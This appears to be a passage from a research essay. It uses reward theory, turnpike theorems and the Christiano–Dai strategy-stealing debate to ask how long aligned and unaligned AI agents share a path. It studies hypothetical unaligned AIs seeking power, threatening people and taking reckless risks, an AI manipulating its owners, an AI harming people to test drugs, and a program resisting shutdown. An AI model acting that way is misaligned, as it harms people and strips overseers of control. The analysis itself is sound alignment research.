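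Amin and Singh showed that an experimenter with enough control could use choices like these to work out an agent's whole reward function, apart from its scale and the added constant. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of states. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same method finds the worst. The experimenter then offers choices between each of the other states and a lottery over the best and worst. Each round adjusts the odds for all these states at once and halves the possible range of each state's score. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 10 + 10 + 7 = 27 environments.

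That experimenter can set any transition probabilities and see what the agent would do in every state. Amin and Singh also imagined an experimenter who could only build walls in a maze. If an agent always takes the shortest route to square x, it might care only about x, or it might also value square y and pass through it when that adds no distance. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. In their example, one maze shows that the agent will go to y if y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven steps away. They also ran simulations on grids of 100 squares, where the most valuable square was worth 10. For the best method that used only one maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged more than 5.

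An aligned agent and an unaligned agent must therefore follow different paths in some possible environment, unless one of them is indifferent to everything. But they may never encounter that environment, or they may encounter it only after both have gathered all the money and computers they need.

### How much would copying cost?

Whether two agents take the same action is a poor measure of how much their disagreement matters. Choosing a different bank might cost a program a few pounds, while choosing the well over the bank could cost it the clinic. Copying loss puts a number on the difference. It is the value an agent loses by following another agent's policy for the first k steps and then switching to its own best policy. If R and V* are the copier's rewards and optimal values, and s₀, s₁, s₂, … are the states reached by following the other agent, the loss is

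Lₖ = V*(s₀) − E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γᵏ⁻¹R(sₖ₋₁) + γᵏV*(sₖ)]

In the earlier example of the fund with ten projects, suppose each program values its favourite project at 1 and the others at 0, with no discounting.

| Copier's favourite | Copied program's favourite | Loss after one step | Loss after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Factory | 0 | 1 |
| Clinic | Well | 1 | 1 |
| Well | Factory | 1 | 1 |

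The clinic program can copy the factory program's first step without losing anything, because the money is still in the bank. If it also copies the second step, it loses everything. For two programs whose favourites are drawn independently, the average loss is 0.18 after one copied step and 0.9 after two.

The last two rows have the same losses only because every project except the favourite is worth nothing. Suppose the copier's value for each project is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Its favourite is then worth 10/11 on average. If its favourite is the well and it follows another program to the bank, it can still have its second favourite, so it loses only 1/11 on average. If its favourite is at the bank and it follows another program to the well, it can have only the well, and it loses 5/11 on average. The programs disagree about one action in both cases, but the average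 loss is five times as large when the copied action uses up the money.

A longer path works the same way. Let the gap at a state be the difference between the copier's best action there and the action it copies, assuming that it acts optimally afterwards. The copying loss is the expected sum of these gaps, with later gaps counting for less:

Lₖ = E[gap₀ + γ gap₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ gapₖ₋₁]

No gap is negative, so the loss never falls as the copier follows for longer. An action that differs from the copier's own choice loses nothing if the copier thinks it is equally good. A hundred different actions that each lose 0.01% of the total value lose at most 1% altogether. A single action can lose more than all of them if it leaves the copier unable to get anything it wants.

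The choice between cash and steel could fall at either end of this range. If the clinic program buys steel as the factory program does and can resell it for 2% less than it paid, it loses about 2% of its money. If nobody will buy the steel, the clinic program may never be able to pay for a clinic.

An agent loses little by copying another agent's move if it can quickly undo it. If it can return to its previous state in one move, it spends one move copying and another going back, so it loses at most 1 + γ times the range of possible rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, that is at most 1.99 out of a possible total of 100. Going back doesn't help if another agent has bought the last available plot in the meantime, but an MDP with one agent can represent that purchase only as part of the environment.

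Shaping doesn't change the copying loss. As Klassen's slides show, it lowers the value of every action at a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the gaps between the actions' values stay the same. Doubling every reward doubles the copying loss, so comparing losses across agents requires dividing each one by something like the difference between that agent's best and worst possible total rewards.

### What do distances between goals predict?

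If an agent follows another agent's policy forever, the copying loss is called regret, which is the difference between what the agent could have achieved and what the other agent's policy achieves for it. Researchers who train systems on learned rewards want to predict regret without training a system first, so they have developed measures of the distance between two reward functions.

Comparing the values of two reward functions directly doesn't show whether they lead to similar behaviour. As Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*, multiplying every reward by a million changes the values enormously without changing behaviour. A reward function with tiny rewards is numerically close to its own negative, but the two rank policies in opposite order.

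Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first puts both reward functions into a standard form that removes any shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between their rewards over a chosen collection of moves, and converts this into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for goals that differ only by shaping and positive rescaling, and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues proved that the first agent's regret from following the second agent's optimal policy is at most

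16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the first agent's rewards, and K is larger when the chosen collection under-represents moves the agents actually make. Copying loss never falls with time, so this is also a limit on the loss after any number of steps. But the limit is loose. K is at least 1, so with γ = 0.99 the distance is multiplied by at least 1,600 times the size of the rewards. Only a very small distance gives a useful guarantee.

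A large EPIC distance doesn't guarantee a large loss. Gleave and colleagues describe an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does. Every policy is equally good there, so regret is zero for any pair of goals. No distance that ignores the environment can therefore guarantee a minimum regret above zero in every environment.

STARC, a family of distances introduced by Skalse and colleagues, depends on the environment. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds regret from above and below. If the distance is small, no change of policy that the second reward function favours can lose much reward under the first, while a large distance means that at least one such change loses a lot. Skalse and colleagues proved that any other distance with these properties must agree with STARC to within constant factors.

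Two agents can have a STARC distance above zero because they disagree about policies that neither would choose. For example, two agents that both put A first but disagree about B and C rank some policies differently. If both can reach A, they still follow the same path, and the copying loss is zero.

Distances of this kind predict regret fairly well in small random environments. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in environments with 32 states and four actions, measuring the regret between optimal policies. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. Estimates are less reliable in larger environments. In a simulated robot arm task, the estimated STARC distance between a reward function and a shaped version of itself was about 0.9, although the true distance was 0. Skalse and colleagues attributed this to sampling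 noise. The estimates still ranked the other reward functions in the expected order, with a random one at about 1.4 and the exact opposite at 1.7.

Even a perfect estimate of the distance between two agents' rewards wouldn't show how long they follow the same path. The example with ten projects has twelve states: the start, the bank and the ten endings. If every possible move counts equally, the correlation between the clinic and factory programs' standardised rewards is −1/11, which makes their EPIC distance 0.74. The distance between the clinic and well programs is the same. Yet the clinic program can copy the factory program's first step without losing any reward, while copying the well program's first step would lose it all of its reward. Any distance that limits regret has to be large for both pairs, because following either program to the end would leave the clinic program with nothing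 it values.

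## How long can two agents share a path before they part?

In the example with ten projects, the clinic and factory programs took the same first step and then diverged. Economists' turnpike theorems show that, in some models, planners who want quite different things at the end still follow the same path for nearly all of a long plan. Turner and colleagues cite these theorems as earlier work on how behaviour converges, alongside research on the independent evolution of flight in different animals.

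Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named turnpike theory after the American word for a toll road in their 1958 textbook *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis*. A driver going a long way does best to join the fast road, even if this adds a few miles at each end, and to leave it near the destination. Similarly, a planner with a long time to build up an economy should first let its stocks grow in whatever proportions grow fastest, and switch to the desired proportions late. *The turnpike property in finite-dimensional nonlinear optimal control* (2014) credits the textbook with the first result of this kind and quotes the book's caveat that if the start and the destination are close together and far from the fast road, "the best route may not touch the turnpike".

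### Capital that doubles

Suppose the clinic and factory programs each start with one unit of general-purpose capital and have 20 periods to use it. In each period, a program can reinvest a unit, which turns it into two, or convert it into one unit of medical or factory equipment, which doesn't grow. Each program's only goal is to have as much of its own equipment as possible at the end.

Both programs should reinvest everything for 19 periods and convert it all in the twentieth. Each then finishes with 2¹⁹ = 524,288 units of equipment, and converting one period earlier would halve that. They act identically in 19 of the 20 periods, and would do so in 99 of 100 in a longer plan, because the conversion takes only one period regardless of the plan's length.

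This depends on the programs having the same deadline. If the factory program expected someone to switch it off after ten periods, it would convert its capital in the tenth, and the programs would share a path for only nine. It also depends on the programs not discounting the future too heavily. Waiting one more period doubles the equipment, so a program that values equipment next period only 0.4 times as much as equipment now would convert its capital immediately.

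### Radner's theorem

With many goods, the fastest way to grow is less obvious. In 1937, the mathematician John von Neumann described an economy with a fixed list of processes. Each process turns certain amounts of some goods into certain amounts of others over one period, and planners can run it at any scale. He proved that, under certain conditions, some mix of processes makes every stock grow by the same factor α, and no mix can make all the stocks grow faster. He also showed there are prices p at which no process can multiply the value of its inputs by more than α.

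Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow argued that long plans should stay close to this mix, but their proof covered only two goods and was not quite complete. Radner (1973), in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal*, a paper that first appeared in 1961, proved a more general result for an agent that cares only about its final stocks. Choose any tolerance ε, and let τ be the number of periods in which the agent's best plan differs from von Neumann's mix by more than ε. Then there is a number N such that

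τ ≤ N for every plan length T

N can depend on ε, on the starting stocks and on what the agent wants at the end, but it doesn't depend on T.

The proof works by adding up losses. Let y₀ be the agent's starting stocks and y_T its final stocks. At the prices p, the value of the stocks grows by at most a factor of α in any period. In a period when the plan is outside the tolerance, the value grows by at most δα, where δ is some number below 1. If this happens τ times, the final value satisfies

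p·y_T ≤ δ^τ α^T p·y₀

Now compare this with a simple alternative. The agent throws away part of its starting stocks so that the rest, y, is in von Neumann's proportions. It then lets everything grow by α each period, which leaves it with α^T y. Let ρ measure how much the agent values its final stocks, and suppose that doubling the stocks doubles ρ. The simple plan is then worth α^T ρ(y), and the best plan must be worth at least as much. If we scale the prices so that ρ never exceeds the market value of the stocks, we get

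α^T ρ(y) ≤ ρ(y_T) ≤ p·y_T ≤ δ^τ α^T p·y₀

The growth factor α^T cancels, and the plan's length disappears with it. What remains is

τ ≤ log(p·y₀/ρ(y)) / log(1/δ)

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the ratio p·y₀/ρ(y) is 4 for the clinic program and 10 for the factory program. The clinic program's best plan spends at most 13 periods away from von Neumann's mix, and the factory program's spends at most 21. In a plan of 1,000 periods, both are therefore close to that mix at the same time for at least 966 periods. In a plan of 30 periods, the bound doesn't guarantee any overlap, because the periods away could total 34.

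The two programs share a path because α, p and von Neumann's mix depend only on the available processes. The agents' goals enter the proof only through ρ, which affects how long each agent can spend off that path. The bound doesn't determine when they are off it, but *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) describes the usual pattern, in which the best path approaches the common one, stays near it for much of the plan, and moves towards its own final state only in the last periods.

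One of the two conditions Radner named as most restrictive is that the agent's preferences over final stocks don't depend on scale, so multiplying two stocks by the same number never changes which one it prefers. A program that wants a single clinic violates this condition. If a clinic costs 1,000 units, the program has enough after ten doublings and no reason to keep accumulating.

The other condition is that only one mix of processes earns the highest profit at the prices p. If several mixes tie, two agents can both grow as fast as possible while doing different things. Economists call the set of tied mixes the von Neumann facet. *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System* (Tsukui, 1966) proves that, in a model of industries that supply one another, efficient plans are exactly on the facet for most of their duration. This is more precise than Radner's conclusion that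 they are near it, but it guarantees a shared path only if the facet contains a single mix.

*Turnpike Theory* (McKenzie, 1976) drops the assumption that technology never changes. It uses the same method of adding up losses but lets technology and preferences vary over time, and its proofs don't require a path on which all stocks grow in fixed proportions. The common path can therefore change direction. If software is the fastest way to grow this year and batteries are next year, two agents could switch from one to the other together. But McKenzie's model has no uncertainty. Two agents that disagreed about which business would grow fastest could choose different paths from the beginning, whatever their final goals.

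### Capital that serves only one goal

The doubling example is unusually favourable to overlap because its capital is general-purpose. Suppose instead that each clinic needs 32 units of general capital and a team of nurses, while each factory needs 32 units and a team of engineers. Training a team takes one unit of capital and five periods.

The best plan is now to reinvest everything for 14 periods, which produces 16,384 units. In period 15, the clinic program spends half of the units on training 8,192 teams of nurses, and the factory program spends half on training engineers. The other half doubles five times to 262,144 units, which is exactly enough for 8,192 clinics or factories in the last period. The programs share 14 periods instead of 19.

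If the clinic program copied for one period too many, training engineers in period 15 as well, it would start period 16 with plenty of money, but its nurses would finish training one period too late. Its copying loss would rise from zero to everything it could have achieved.

The programs part much earlier if specialised capital grows faster than general capital. Suppose each program can enter a business that is useful only for its own goal, medical supplies for clinics or steel for factories. Entering costs half the program's capital, but the rest then grows by a factor of 2.2 per period instead of 2. With n periods of growth left, specialising multiplies the final amount of equipment by

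½ × 1.1ⁿ

This is below 1 for seven periods and above 1 for eight. The program loses the same fraction of its capital no matter when it enters, so if entering is worthwhile, it should enter immediately. In the 20-period plan, both programs specialise in the first period and finish with about three times the equipment they would have had otherwise.

| Kind of capital | Shared periods in a plan of 8 | In a plan of 20 | In a plan of 100 |
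|---|---|---|---|
| All general | 7 | 19 | 99 |
| Specialists take five periods to train | 2 | 14 | 94 |
| Specialised business grows faster | 7 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, unlike in the usual turnpike result, a longer plan makes the programs less alike because each has time to make up for what it loses by specialising. Radner's second condition fails here because medical supplies and steel grow equally fast, so no single mix is best.

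A market for used businesses could put both programs on the same path again. Suppose medical supplies still grow by 2.2 but steel grows by only 2.1, and a program can sell its medical supplier just before the last period for 80% of its value in general capital. In the 20-period plan, the factory program would finish with nearly twice as much factory equipment if it sold medical supplies for 19 periods as it would if it sold steel. Both programs would then run medical suppliers until the last period.

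An aligned and an unaligned agent are more likely to stay on the same path for a long time if most of what they gather is easy to resell or put to another use. Money is easy to redirect in this way, as Christiano argued, and so is computing power that an agent can rent out. The trust of a particular group of people is harder to sell. If influence based on such trust grows faster than money, agents with different goals may have reason to part early.

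### Value along the way

Radner's agent doesn't care what happens before the end, but the owners of an aligned program probably do. Suppose they want it to spend a tenth of its capital in each period on treating patients who are ill now. Its capital then grows by a factor of 1.8 per period instead of 2. Both programs reinvest in the same business, but their spending decisions differ in every period. After 19 periods, the aligned program has about 71,000 units and the factory program has 524,288, more than seven times as much.

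Turnpike theorems can still hold for agents that care about what happens along the way. In Ramsey growth models, the planner adds up the benefits of consumption in every period. A long plan again stays near one path for most of its length, but that path can depend on what the planner values. Two planners who value different kinds of consumption can therefore have different turnpikes, and making their plans longer would then increase the time they spend on different paths.

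If the agents differ only in how they value the final state, they can also share a turnpike. *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model* proved such a result for discounted MDPs, and *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) gives a short proof. Suppose two agents earn the same rewards at each of T steps but different final rewards, which depend on where they finish. Then, for some number K, each agent's first T − K steps include only actions that would be optimal if the shared rewards continued forever.

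The proof relies on discounting. With k steps left, replacing an endless future with a final reward changes the value of any state by at most γᵏM, where M is the largest difference between the final reward and the value of continuing forever. Let Δ be the smallest loss from taking an action that isn't optimal in the endless problem. Once γᵏM is less than Δ/2, the final reward cannot make such an action optimal. With γ = 0.9, M = 10 and Δ = 0.6, this is true whenever at least 34 steps remain. If the same figures hold for both agents and each state has only one optimal action, they act identically for the first 66 steps of a 100-step plan.

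*Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that the smallest sufficient K is finite for any fixed discount factor but, in nearly all MDPs, grows without limit as the discount factor approaches certain values. In the proof above, the bound on K grows when two actions are almost equally good, because Δ is then close to zero.

This theorem gives no information about two agents that share no rewards before the end. If every reward before the end is zero, every action is optimal in the endless problem, so the agents could act differently at every step without contradicting the theorem. Piunovskiy notes that the result is useful only when the optimal action is unique. The clinic and factory programs in the doubling example are rewarded only for their final stocks, so the way capital grows, rather than this theorem, explains why they agree.

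The MDP result may be a better model of two AI systems that developers have trained to value the same everyday work. Two bookkeeping programs might both value accurate accounts today but value different outcomes when the business closes. With enough discounting, that difference would hardly affect how they keep the books until the closure approached. But using this as evidence that agents with unrelated goals behave alike would be circular, because the theorem assumes that the agents share most of their values.

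### Early choices that can't be undone

Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, review results from optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time. For a wide class of problems with long time horizons, the best path spends most of its time near a steady state, wherever it starts and finishes. Two agents that start in different places would then come together later.

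Other systems have more than one steady state. *Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control* (2026) considers problems that lack some of the usual structural assumptions. A best path can still spend most of its time near a steady state, but which one may depend on where the path began, and sometimes no single steady state attracts all the best paths. If two agents make different irreversible choices in the first period, they start the rest of the plan from different points and may never come together.

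Minimum sizes have this effect in business. Suppose capital doubles in any period that begins with at least 10 units and otherwise shrinks by a tenth. The two programs each start with 11 units, but the clinic program's owners require it to spend 2 units on an audit before it may trade. The factory program's capital then doubles every period, while the clinic program's falls from 9 units towards zero. If capital always doubled, the audit would have put the clinic program less than a third of a period behind.

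In a more realistic version from growth theory, production becomes more efficient as it expands from a small scale, and there can then be a critical level of starting capital. Planners who start above this level build up their capital, while equally well-informed planners who start below it run theirs down. The level depends partly on how patient the planners are. A small early difference between an aligned and an unaligned agent could therefore last for the whole plan, even if neither makes a mistake.

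### Exploring before choosing a goal

So far, the agents have known how their world works. An agent that doesn't know this may begin by exploring, and what it learns could serve many goals, much like general capital. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) proved that a single round of exploration can be enough to plan for every possible reward function.

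In their setting, a learner explores an unknown MDP in episodes of H steps without receiving any rewards. It then has to stop exploring. Someone gives it a reward function, perhaps chosen to be as awkward as possible, and it has to find a good policy using only the data it has collected. If the world has S states and A actions, and the learner may fall short of the best possible total reward by at most ε, the number of episodes it needs is at most of order

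H⁵S²A/ε²

ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that matters less when ε is small. After that, it can plan for any number of reward functions without collecting more data.

For each state and each step of an episode, the algorithm first trains a policy to be in that state at that step, using a reward of 1 for success. It then runs a random mixture of these policies and uses the recorded results to estimate the probability of each transition. It can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach, because they contribute very little to the total reward under any policy. Once someone supplies a real reward function, the algorithm plans as if its estimates were the true probabilities.

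The clinic and factory programs could both use this algorithm. Their paths would be identical throughout the exploration phase, however long it lasted, and they would end up with the same map of their world. They would then use that map to make different plans.

But the guarantee shows only that this phase would be enough for each program, not that either would choose it. The clinic program knows it wants a clinic, so it has little reason to study the steel market. Jin and colleagues proved that any algorithm with their guarantee needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes, while a learner that knows its reward in advance needs only about SAH²/ε². With 1,000 states, preparing for every goal could therefore take roughly 1,000 times as many episodes as preparing for one.

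Exploring without a reward isn't always harder than exploring with one. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that it is no harder in linear MDPs, where a known list of features determines the transition probabilities through a linear formula. Even then, an agent that knows its goal would find the two ways of exploring only about equally attractive.

An aligned agent has more reason to explore broadly if its owners haven't decided what they want, but they may be choosing from a short list, such as a clinic or a school. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2020) describes an algorithm that prepares an agent for N reward functions rather than every possible one. The bound on the number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to the number of states, S, rather than S², and to the logarithm of N, so going from ten possible goals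 to a million multiplies the bound by only six. An agent with a list of possible goals can therefore prepare for all of them with less exploration than it would need if any goal were possible.

The setting also leaves out the consequences of exploring. No reward counts during the exploration phase, and every episode starts afresh. To learn what an action does, the learner has to try it repeatedly, including in states that it would later avoid. A program that explored a real business this way would sometimes empty the bank account or dismiss the staff to learn the result, and it couldn't undo either by starting a new episode. The factory program might accept this damage if it could still build as many factories later, but the clinic program's owners would also care about what happened to the staff.

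## What makes an aligned agent's path differ?

So far, the clinic and factory programs have differed mostly in what they would buy with their capital. The owners of an aligned program may also care about what happens while it gathers that capital, such as whether anyone gets hurt and whether they stay in charge. Several of the eleven ways Christiano thought strategy-stealing could fail arise from preferences like these.

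Lukas Finnveden, a commenter under Christiano's post, grouped the failures by cause. One is that some goals are easier to pursue than others, for example because it is easier to check whether an AI or an institution is serving them. Another is that humans want more than influence over the distant future, such as staying alive and keeping in touch with the world without going insane. Finnveden put threats and similar failures in a separate group because they arise only when rivals can destroy value as well as compete for it.

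### Keeping people alive and free to decide

The factory program can store its goal in a small file and keep copies in several buildings, but the clinic program can't, because its goal is to do what its owners want and they haven't finished deciding. If they die, nobody can tell it whether to build a clinic or a school. Christiano calls this dependence on living people "a big extra liability".

An AI that cared only about paperclips could exploit an aligned AI by threatening to release a plague, or by ruining the ecosystems that people rely on. Even if nobody makes such a threat, the aligned AI may have to pay for vaccines and shelters while the paperclip AI buys more computers.

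Christiano replied that the imbalance could also be reversed, since machines depend on complex infrastructure that may be harder to protect than an ecosystem. In an extreme case, he thought, people could go into cold storage and let their AI revive them later. He considered this workable, although most people would be very unhappy if it were necessary, and he thought it almost certainly won't be.

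A rival could defeat the clinic program without killing the owners, by changing what they want. People could protect themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but Christiano doubted that they would accept this. They might hide from a plague, but giving up contact with other people is harder.

The clinic program itself could also gain by manipulating its owners. If it talked them into choosing the clinic today, it could start training nurses at once and stop holding cash in case they chose the school. An aligned agent has to give up that gain, because its task is to carry out whatever its owners decide without manipulating them to make its own work easier.

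An open-ended goal can also be an advantage. Christiano compares two 16th-century nobles. One has very specific wishes about the distant future and no clear way to act on them. The other thinks later generations will be wiser and should get what they want, so he only has to wait and stop his civilisation from doing anything rash. An aligned agent whose owners trust their descendants is in a similar position to the second noble, as long as the descendants are still there to decide.

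### Paying for the present

People spend much of what they have on their own lives. Christiano considers an AI that has 1% of the world's resources and puts all of it into influencing the future, while humans put in only a tenth of their 99%. The AI then supplies about 9% of all the resources used for that purpose.

He thought this would give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. His approach is to look only at the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. Someone who cares less about the long term starts with a smaller stake in it, but that stake can grow as fast as anyone else's.

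Whether the factory program gains its advantage only once depends on what people want. Suppose again that capital doubles every period and each program starts with one unit. If the clinic program's owners want a tenth of a unit spent on patients every period, the program can set aside a tenth of a unit at the start. Each period, this doubles to two tenths, and the program spends one tenth on patients and keeps the other to double again. The rest of its capital grows undisturbed, so the program always has 90% as much to invest as the factory program.

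The result changes if the owners want a tenth of *all* the capital spent on patients each period, as in the earlier example. The clinic program then falls further behind every period, and after 99 periods it has about 0.003% as much capital as the factory program. Christiano's reply therefore works for wants that stay the same size, such as enough food, but not for wants that grow with wealth.

Wei Dai called the reply "too glib" for another reason. People might conclude, after enough thought, that they should have cared much more about the long term all along. If so, even a one-time advantage for unaligned AI could deprive them of much of the value the universe could have had for them.

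### How much risk is power worth?

Two agents can both want more power and still disagree about how much danger to accept for it. Tarsney describes a choice between staying in a weaker position and trying for a stronger one, with a probability p of ending up with a bad outcome instead. Trying is better on average if

(1 − p) × value with power + p × value of the bad outcome > value without power

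Rearranging this gives the highest risk the agent will accept:

p < (value with power − value without power) / (value with power − value of the bad outcome)

Suppose power is worth 1 to both programs and the bad outcome is worth 0. The factory program expects to achieve almost nothing without power, so its present position is worth 0.1, and it accepts a risk of up to (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0), or 90%. The aligned program's owners already live fairly well, so its present position is worth 0.8, and it accepts a risk of up to 20%. If the risk is 10%, both programs try for power. If the risk is 50%, trying is worth 0.5 to each, so the factory program tries and the aligned program does not.

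Many small risks can also make the two programs act differently. Suppose a route to power has several steps, each with an independent 5% chance of ending in the bad outcome, and the power comes only after the last step. The aligned program will accept a route of up to four steps, because the chance of getting through four is 81%. The factory program will accept up to 44 steps. On a ten-step route, the factory program will take the first step and the aligned program won't, even though the aligned program would accept a 5% risk if one step were enough.

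The bad outcome may also be much worse for one program than for the other. Suppose a cheap chemical process would make either program powerful but might poison the town. If the aligned program values a poisoned town at −9 instead of 0, the highest risk of poisoning it will accept falls from 20% to 2%. The factory program will accept any risk of poisoning if the poison wouldn't harm its factories, because it would lose nothing it values.

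These limits depend on an agent's circumstances as well as its goal. If the aligned program's owners are about to lose nearly everything, its present position might also be worth only 0.1, and it would then accept a 90% risk. An unaligned agent that already has most of what it wants would be cautious. Tarsney is most interested in how likely an agent is to seek power when it will probably fail and lose a lot as a result, but he leaves that question for later work.

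An agent can also be reckless because it has a small share of the world's influence. If it has 1% and a chance to double that, it would accept up to a (2 − 1)/2, or 50%, risk that everyone dies. A coalition with 99% can gain at most one more percentage point, so it would accept a risk of at most (100 − 99)/100, or 1%. Finnveden points out that smaller groups have less reason to help keep the risk of extinction low, but benefit just as much when larger groups do so.

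Copying an unaligned AI's risky steps makes a catastrophe more likely. The symmetry argument behind strategy-stealing divides humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and lets every group do what the AI does. If the AI takes a step with a 1% chance of killing everyone, and all 99 groups copy it with independent risks, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the groups causes the disaster.

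Christiano didn't think recklessness was a big problem, because it seems much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. Dai answered that some people do want to kill everyone, for example to end all suffering, and could build AIs with that goal. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage. But his argument about recklessness covers only the most extreme accidents. The 20% limit applies equally to a gamble that could bankrupt the owners, and accidents of that size are common.

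### Means that an agent won't use

Thorstad argues that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence combines two claims that need separate arguments. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as money, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because an agent has many goals and may not sacrifice all the others to advance one.

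He refuses to rob a bank because he values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law as well as money. He might compromise on these values from time to time, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a great gain.

The argument for catastrophe depends on a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad points out that almost everyone pursues some money, but far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing, so expecting to fail isn't their only reason for not trying.

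A defender of the convergence thesis could correctly reply that maximising expected utility already takes scruples into account, since an agent can value a clinic less if stolen money paid for it. But this means that knowing how useful money is to two agents isn't enough to predict how each will get it.

An example that Thorstad takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell shows how an aligned and an unaligned agent's paths could diverge. Someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the medical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds. An aligned system given the same task could read the same literature and propose the same compounds, but it would not give people tumours to test them.

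Thorstad put the tumour plan to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that systems with a good grasp of morality are less likely to do something terrible in pursuit of a badly worded goal. This is a fair reply to the worry that an AI will misread its instructions, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do if it understood the moral objection but cared more about something else.

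Christiano accepted that scruples about how to acquire resources could make strategy-stealing fail. An agent without such scruples might pull ahead, and people with strong scruples would probably have to join forces to stop it. He generally expected people's short-term preferences to be compatible with defending themselves and acquiring resources, though he wasn't confident. Most ways of making money break no strong taboo, but his view requires that this be true of the fastest way.

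Dai suggested that the best way for an unaligned AI to gain resources might involve something humans couldn't bring themselves to copy, such as running huge numbers of programs that can suffer. An AI might even choose such a method deliberately to keep humans from copying it. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure whether this was possible.

Tarsney acknowledges that an agent could also be averse to power itself, however it is gained. This would change its path far more than a scruple about theft would. A program that won't steal can still earn money honestly, perhaps more slowly, but one that dislikes having power would turn down the honest money too, or take no more than its owners needed for the clinic.

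### Can an AI that defers to people keep up?

Dai's most general objection is that human users make mistakes that an ideal planner wouldn't. Many researchers want an AI to be corrigible, meaning that it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. Dai argued that if corrigibility means respecting users' mistakes, a corrigible AI will do much worse than one that understands users' true goals and plans for them with superhuman skill. Unaligned AIs would make this worse by exploiting the mistakes. One such mistake is failing to understand a complicated strategy, which prevents people from copying it.

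Christiano answered that the AI's orders would be closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to naive ones such as "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday or fixing one bug without causing others. He suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that his AI would be safe and broadly when arguing that it could compete.

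Christiano explained that the narrow versions were steps in training and were never meant to be more capable than the person overseeing them. The finished AI would learn from an even smarter AI, whose estimates of what each resource is worth would draw on everything unaligned AIs know. It would try to satisfy users' short-term "preferences-on-reflection", which are what they would want for the near future if they had thought the matter through. He argued that the idea makes no sense otherwise, because if users can't tell whether they are in control of a situation, their wish to stay in control has to mean more than their present impression of it.

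The word "short-term" also confused other readers. One commenter listed six things it could mean. Another, abramdemski, worried that an AI serving only short-term preferences would feed us sweets, since we like the taste and refuse them only for our later health. Christiano replied that people judge the near future partly by what it will lead to. He usually meant short-term preferences for things like control, knowledge and resources.

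Dai also asked what would happen if users didn't recognize the value of some resource, such as a good location, a reputation, or a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano answered that users don't have to recognize it themselves. If they expect what other agents are gathering to be more useful than what their own AI is, they would want it to do what the others are doing, and the AI can work this out.

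This answer makes it more plausible that an aligned agent could match an unaligned one, but it changes what the humans control. Suppose the owners try to switch the program off, and the program believes that on reflection they would want it to keep running. Dai pointed out that a program following their reflective preferences would then resist the shutdown. Christiano replied that being corrigible is different from satisfying reflective preferences. People might want to enforce corrigibility in every case as a safeguard, even when they wouldn't prefer it on reflection.

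With that safeguard, the two agents start to act differently as soon as the owners ask for a shutdown. Without it, they can act alike for longer, but the outcome then depends on how well the AI predicts what its owners would think. It would have to learn the right way to extend their thinking, and Dai added that it would have to identify the right people and start from an accurate picture of their minds. Christiano agreed that the main risk was still failing to get an AI to try to do the right thing.

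Supervision also takes time. Suppose the clinic program spends one period in five waiting for its owners to review its plans, and its capital doesn't grow while it waits. Over 20 periods its capital doubles 16 times instead of 20, so it finishes with a sixteenth of what it could have had. Using reflective preferences would remove this delay, because the program could predict the outcome of the review instead of waiting for it. But then the owners couldn't catch a wrong prediction before the program acted on it.

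### Goals that are easier to serve

In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger suggested a way for an aligned AI to avoid some of this delay. He notes that some strategies an AI needs to compete may be hard to justify to its overseers. If the AI could show that a strategy was value-neutral, it could skip the usual review. A planning method is value-neutral if it doesn't favour some goals over others. If people with many different goals each began using it, their shares of the world's resources would stay the same.

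The clinic program might be able to show this for a general method of cutting electricity costs, which would help a clinic, a school or a factory about equally, but it couldn't for a method that worked only when the goal was easy to count.

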